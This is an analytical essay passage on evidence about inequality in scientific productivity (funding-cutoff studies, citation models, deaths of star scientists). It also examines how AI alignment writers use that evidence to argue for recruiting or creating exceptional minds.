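Even a steady rise in inequality with age would be weak evidence for either side. In the imaginary population with feedback, the Gini index of total output falls from about 0.72 after five years to 0.52 after 24, because fewer people have no papers. Inequality can rise if some scientists gain more from each success than others do, but that explanation again relies on differences between people. It can also rise without feedback if abler scientists improve faster.

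### Just above and just below the funding line

A better test compares scientists who are alike except in their success. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, came close to this by studying a Dutch national programme that awards early-career grants of €250,000. Committees rank the applicants, and everyone above a cutoff gets the money. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff have nearly the same scores, so chance largely decides which of them win. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest ranks of winners with the two highest ranks of losers.

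Twenty-six percent of the narrow winners later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 percent of the narrow losers. After eight years, the winners had received on average about €180,000 more in later funding than the losers, not counting the first grant. By 2018, 28 percent of the winners were full professors, compared with 19 percent of the losers. There was no such jump between neighbouring ranks elsewhere on the list.

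Part of the gap arose because the losers were less likely to apply for the mid-career grant: 40 percent did, compared with 59 percent of the winners. If they had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15 percent would have won a grant instead of 10 percent, which would have closed about a third of the gap.

This is strong evidence of feedback in funding and posts. But Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the cutoff. That counts against explaining the concentration of papers by cumulative advantage in grants, at least among people near the cutoff. Some of those who missed out probably found other money, and a grant might make more difference to someone who would otherwise have had no laboratory.

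A much larger replication found a smaller effect. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) analysed 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26 percent of applicants who won early-career funding later won further funding, compared with 15 percent of those who missed out the first time. Among the 1,699 applicants closest to the funding cutoff, the figures were 20 and 18 percent, with about a 9 percent chance that the true difference was zero or negative. So most of the 11-point gap seems to come from pre-existing differences between applicants, and only two or three points from the grant.

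Those existing differences may include ability and the reputation of an applicant's supervisor or university. To include applicants further from the funding line, Traag and colleagues built a statistical model that infers each applicant's quality from citations and review scores. In the model, an average applicant had a 36 percent chance of applying again within five years after a success and 29 percent after a rejection. Earlier funding did not clearly improve later review scores. It led to further funding mainly by making applicants more likely to apply again, which also explained some of the effect in the Dutch study. Among applicants near the funding line, there was again no evidence that early funding raised the citation impact of their later work overall.

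The new study's design is weaker in one respect, because most of its programmes had no strict cutoff and Traag and colleagues had to estimate one. They also had no data on applications to other funders. If rejected applicants tend to apply elsewhere, the true effect on total funding is smaller still.

### A stable personal factor

Roberta Sinatra and colleagues looked for lasting differences between careers. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), they studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and measured each paper by its citations in the ten years after publication. As in the work of Liu and colleagues, a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their papers.

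Scientists' most-cited papers don't cluster late in their careers, as they would if every success brought more attention to the next paper. This is evidence against strong feedback in citations per paper, but it doesn't settle whether success helps scientists write more papers.

Chance alone did not fit the data either. Some physicists' papers did consistently better than others', by more than luck and different numbers of papers would produce. Sinatra and colleagues therefore modelled the citations to a paper as

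c = Q × p

where p is the luck of the particular paper, which varies from one paper to the next in the same way for everyone, and Q is a factor that belongs to the scientist. With the same luck, a scientist whose Q is 10 gets five times the citations of one whose Q is 2. Q stayed roughly constant over a career. A strict equal-odds rule would give everyone the same Q, so the result agrees with Forthmann and Dumas's finding that neurosurgeons differed in their hit rates.

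This is the best evidence in the citation record for lasting individual differences, but a lasting difference need not be innate. Researchers calculate Q, in effect, from a scientist's typical citation count, so anything that regularly raises citations raises Q. A physicist who joins a leading department at 30 is often still in one at 55, with good students, well-connected colleagues and a fashionable subject. Training could also have a permanent effect. The laureates in Merton's study said they had learned from eminent teachers how to recognise an important problem.

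Feedback could even create a stable Q if it acts early. If a well-known supervisor gets a student's first papers noticed, and the resulting reputation lasts for the rest of the student's career, the advantage will look like a personal trait. Requiring a 20-year career also excludes everyone who dropped out, yet in Price's model success and failure act mainly by affecting who drops out. Studying how Q changes when scientists move between institutions would be more informative than showing that it is stable among those who stay.

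### When a star scientist dies

Because an eminent scientist's death leaves most of the field in place, it can help show what that person contributed. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The scientists who died had evidently contributed something their colleagues could not easily replace.

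That might have been money, contacts or ideas. The loss depended more on whether collaborators worked on similar topics than on whether they had been physically or socially close to the star, which suggests they lost ideas. This favours the view that stars differ from their colleagues in what they can contribute, and not only in how much credit they receive. We cannot infer from this how they came to differ, because by the time they died, these scientists had had years of good students and generous funding, and the experience that comes with both.

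Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin then studied how research fields changed after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). After a death, the scientist's collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the scientist's areas of research, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8 percent more. Papers by these non-collaborators drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

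Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to enter the field while the star was alive. A star's close associates sometimes control journals and grants, and newcomers may also expect to lose an argument with the field's leading figure. In either case, part of the star's share of the field's output displaced work that others would have done. A star's publication record therefore overstates how much the field would have lost without that person, even if the star was more able than everyone else in it.

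## How alignment writers use the evidence, 2021 to 2026

Some writers on AI alignment think the field needs exceptional minds. They expect its central problems to be too hard for today's scientists, and they expect the first serious mistake with an AI system more capable than any person to be irreversible.

Few alignment writers cite Lotka, Price or any other measurement of scientific output. Most argue from examples, usually Albert Einstein and the mathematician John von Neumann. The essayist Gwern Branwen comes closest to the older literature in *Leaky Pipelines*, which builds on Shockley's multiplication of eight factors but lists the laws of Lotka and Price only as related topics. The most careful review is *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), by Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd, who belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the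 most good. They considered all kinds of work and asked whether recruiters can identify future top performers.

Lotka's and Price's laws appear in forum discussions of how the field will grow. By one estimate, about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, and under Price's law 20 of them would do half the work. Price's law describes shares of output, not totals, so it doesn't support the conclusion some drew that output would grow far more slowly than the number of researchers. Under Lotka's law with a fixed exponent, doubling the number of authors doubles the number at every level of productivity, so recruiting more people also brings in more exceptionally productive ones.

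### Arguments from Einstein and von Neumann

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for making humans smarter in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think people are nowhere near solving alignment, though they don't consider it unsolvable. They also think a researcher's belief in having found a solution is poor evidence of having found one. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who wrongly believed they knew how to turn lead into gold. Their example of someone who did better is Einstein, who arrived at general relativity by thinking hard about a few early hints, long before satellite clocks made its effects plain. They suggest that people "augmented one or two steps beyond" Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising,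 and might expect to succeed only when they would succeed.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about judgement, which counts of papers and citations hardly measure. If Simonton's equal-odds rule is right, the most productive scientists are no better than their colleagues at telling in advance which attempts will work. The rule doesn't refute the claim, because citations don't show whether an idea is correct, but it does suggest that scientists can have great success without the self-knowledge Yudkowsky and Soares hope for. They call the prospects of enhancement very uncertain and recommend it as one option among several.

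Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) covers ways to raise human cognitive ability, for example by genetic or other biological means. He aims for many people with cognitive ability 7 standard deviations (SD) above the mean. He thinks getting safely through the creation of advanced AI will require solving philosophical problems that the present population can't solve in the few decades available. He stops at 7 SD because going further would add unnecessary risk.

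On a normal curve, about one person in a billion is above 6 SD and about one in 800 billion is above 7. With 8 billion people alive, about eight would be above 6 SD, and there is about a 1 percent chance that anyone is above 7. Even among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, the expected number above 7 SD is 0.13, so Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people of a kind that has probably never existed. Nobody can measure ability at that level. Test designers scale IQ scores to fit a normal curve, so "7 SD" describes how rare a person would be, not how much better they would think.

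Benson-Tilsen's preferred method is to conceive children from cells with many gene variants linked to higher IQ. Scores that add up such variants explain just over 12 percent of the variance in IQ. The square root of that is about a third, so he estimates that selecting for a score 10 SD higher would raise IQ by a little over 3.3 SD, or 50 points. From an average starting point, that is less than half of his goal. The estimate assumes that effects measured in ordinary people keep adding up in a genome with far more of these variants than anyone has. He says the main unsolved problem is giving such a cell the chemical state it needs to develop into a healthy child.

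Benson-Tilsen gives his wider reasons in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). People usually learn by trial and error, but he thinks the first failure with superhuman AI would kill everyone, so researchers must get the theory right beforehand. He also applies a "reversal test". Making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger, and it would be a coincidence if the present level were exactly the best, so more intelligence would probably help. Critics object that some of the extra clever people would build dangerous AI faster. Benson-Tilsen accepts that they might, but replies that keeping clever people out of such work is another hard problem that needs more brainpower. He says he partly defers to Yudkowsky on the whole question.

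One reader of the overview thought that a single person at 7 SD would probably be enough. The reader argued that people above about 6.3 SD can study and improve their own thinking, so their advantage grows much faster from there. The example was again Einstein, who found general relativity well before other physicists would have, and whom a large team could hardly have helped. Benson-Tilsen replied that even a supergenius can do only one thing at a time and might not want to work on the problem. He wanted many geniuses, as in the Manhattan Project, and saw no reason to expect a sharp change near 6.3 SD. The reader admitted basing the idea on eyeballing a handful of famous people.

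In 2023, Soares gave a different reason for doubting that adding researchers speeds up alignment work. He observed that skilled alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", because each new one with their own vision starts in a new direction and doesn't speed up the others. Assistants and good support might double such a researcher's speed. In his simplest model, every direction takes 30 years of study to reach a solution, so a hundred researchers take as long as one.

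That result depends on every direction taking equally long. If the times instead vary at random, following an exponential distribution with an average of 30 years, the first of ten independent researchers finishes after three years on average, as if the ten had divided the work perfectly. If each direction takes at least 20 years, plus an exponentially distributed time averaging ten years, the first finishes after 21 years on average. How much adding researchers helps therefore depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence, which nobody has measured for alignment. Soares expected variation to save some time, but not necessarily much.

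Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, applies the idea of heavy-tailed impact to recruitment. He used to think that the people who worried about AI early had been lucky, but now thinks they were good at reasoning about it. He therefore tries to reach the very best people instead of recruiting many. He thinks a disproportionate share of the field's best thinkers are still those who joined first. Cumulative advantage would produce the same impression, since early arrivals set the terms of the debate and build up reputations. Ngo has also suggested that founders may seem brilliant because they know their own framework better than anyone who joins later. Finding the best people is also expensive and error-prone, so even a recruiter who wanted only them might have to approach many others.

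### Four claims and the objections to them

None of these writers derives the need for exceptional minds from the productivity data step by step. Such an argument would have to combine four claims:

1. A few people produce a large share of a field's important work.
2. Differences in ability cause much of this concentration.
3. The relation between ability and output continues beyond the ablest people alive.
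4. Alignment resembles the fields in which researchers have measured output.

The share of scientific output that the top few produce depends on the comparison group. Using the model that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to scientific careers, Daniel and Todd estimate that among scientists with long careers, the most-cited 1 percent get about 7 percent of citations and the most prolific 1 percent write 4 percent of papers. The 41.7 percent that Ioannidis and colleagues reported is higher partly because their comparison included people who published only once. Four to seven times the average is the better guide for choosing between exceptional and merely good alignment researchers, since both groups would have research careers anyway.

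Daniel and Todd also say that the top 1 percent of workers in jobs such as cooking produce 3.7 percent of the output, which would make scientists' paper counts hardly more unequal than cooks' output. That figure is probably too high. If cooks' output followed a normal curve, a 3.7 percent share would require a standard deviation as large as the average, and about a sixth of cooks would have negative output, which is impossible.

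Other objections concern the claim that ability causes the concentration. Readers of Daniel and Todd's forum post about the review argued that a small advantage can bring a much larger reward. The top 1 percent of bestselling authors stay on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times as long as the median bestselling author, but they may be only slightly better writers, because most buyers choose the same few books. Scientists may likewise all cite one paper even when the next best is nearly as good. A funder who backed the second-best researcher might then lose very little.

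Daniel and Todd agreed that differences in success can be larger than differences in talent. Todd added that heavy tails can come from multiplying two normally distributed traits, such as intelligence and effort, as well as from popularity. The effect is small with only two traits. If they are independent and each has a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, as IQ does, the top 1 percent of people account for only about 1.6 percent of the total.

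A small edge can still matter a great deal if people either solve a problem completely or fail. *How much do people differ in productivity?*, Todd's summary of the review for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes tasks in which every step has to go right. Someone who gets each of 50 steps right 99 percent of the time completes the whole task about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for someone who gets each step right 95 percent of the time. If alignment is such a task, slightly more reliable researchers could be much more likely to succeed, but this reason for wanting them doesn't depend on how papers are distributed among researchers.

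Daniel and Todd's main caution is that concentrated results don't imply that anyone could have predicted who would do best. A lottery makes a few people rich even though every ticket has the same chance. Success in science is partly predictable. For example, scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, predict later success in mathematics. But Todd's best guess is that predictable differences are usually smaller than past results suggest, and the review left both of them a little less confident that very large ones are widespread.

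Recruits selected for extreme ability could be much less productive, on average, than the scientists whom historians later single out. Suppose output follows a lognormal distribution in which each SD multiplies it by 3.5, as in Shockley's Brookhaven data. A scientist whose output is 4 SD above the middle produces about 150 times as much as a typical colleague. Someone who scores 4 SD above average on a test that correlates at 0.5 with the logarithm of output would typically produce 3.5², or about 12, times as much as that colleague. If the correlation is 0.19, as in the meta-analysis that Wai and Brown cite, that person would typically produce only 2.6 times as much.

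Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, doubts that the best minds are 10 or 100 times better than other leading scientists. He thinks there are perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 top contributors across all fields and that ability levels off among them, with von Neumann nowhere near ten times as good as Einstein or the mathematician Terence Tao. He argues that if such gaps were possible, there should be a few examples among the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He also thinks von Neumann's speed at mental calculation, which was more useful before computers, inflated his reputation.

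Most of those 100 billion people never had a chance to do science. Even if they all had, a normal curve would put the most able of them at about 6.7 SD above the mean, compared with about 6.3 for the most able of the 8 billion alive now. One would therefore expect the plateau Cannell describes whether or not ability above 7 SD would bring great returns.

By the same arithmetic, one enhanced person could add only a limited amount. If each SD of ability multiplied output by 3.5, which assumes that ability explains all of Shockley's spread in output, someone 7 SD above the mean would produce about 2.4 times as much as the most able person alive. Unless returns rise much more steeply at that level, most of the benefit of Benson-Tilsen's plan would come from having many such people. Daniel and Todd advise caution with any extrapolation of this kind, because curves that fit the observed data equally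 well can differ outside its range.

Some alignment researchers argue that no single person could solve alignment the way Einstein developed general relativity. They say that judging a serious proposal requires cognitive science, law, political science, game theory, control theory and computer science, which is more than any person or small group can master. Others reply that nobody knows yet what a solution will look like, so it is too early to rule out one that a single person could find. Even if the work needs many disciplines, more capable researchers could each master more of them.

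The alignment writers' own premises also make it harder to apply this evidence to alignment. Scientists build their records over many attempts, while experiments and criticism weed out the failures. Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen think that superhuman AI will allow no second attempt. The more alignment differs from ordinary science in this way, the less one can infer from the productivity of ordinary scientists about who would succeed at it. They could answer that much of the work is theory, or experiments on weaker systems, where researchers can recover from mistakes. But under those conditions, larger numbers of good researchers would also make more progress.

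### Raising the average adds geniuses too

A small rise in average ability greatly increases the number of people at the top, so the choice between a few exceptional minds and many good ones is less stark than it seems. Suppose ability follows a normal curve and everyone gains a third of an SD, or five IQ points. Before the gain, about 1 person in 31,600 is above +4 SD. Afterward, everyone who had been above +3.67 SD, about 1 person in 8,100, would be above the old +4 SD mark. A country of 100 million would have about 12,300 such people instead of 3,200.

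The proportional increase is larger at higher thresholds. The number of people above +6 SD worldwide would rise about sevenfold, from eight to nearly 60. But the chance of even one person above +7 SD would still be only about 10 percent, so this would not achieve Benson-Tilsen's goal.

The result also depends heavily on the spread. If the spread narrowed by 8 percent while the average rose, the number of people above +4 SD would not change. If it narrowed by 10 percent, that number would fall by about a quarter. Measures that mainly help people at the bottom could narrow the spread. For example, Benson-Tilsen calls ending lead poisoning a priority but doesn't expect it to raise the highest level of intelligence much.

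### Whether AI will get there first

Even if all four claims are true, enhancement could come too late, because AI may supply exceptional reasoning sooner. A child born in 2027 will turn 20 in 2047. OpenAI has already reported that AI has made progress on questions that mathematicians and computer scientists had been unable to answer for years, in fields such as geometry, cryptography and complexity theory.

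Progress on everyday research is less even. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up the company's own work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

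Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve what the best human researchers cannot would already be dangerous, and that nobody could tell whether its proposals for alignment were safe. A computer can check a formal proof in mathematics line by line, but no such check exists for a claim that an AI system will behave well. They agree that enhanced people could not win a race against the AI companies. Their plan requires many enhanced researchers working for years or decades, so the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement makes stopping AI development the first step, which people of ordinary ability would have to bring about.
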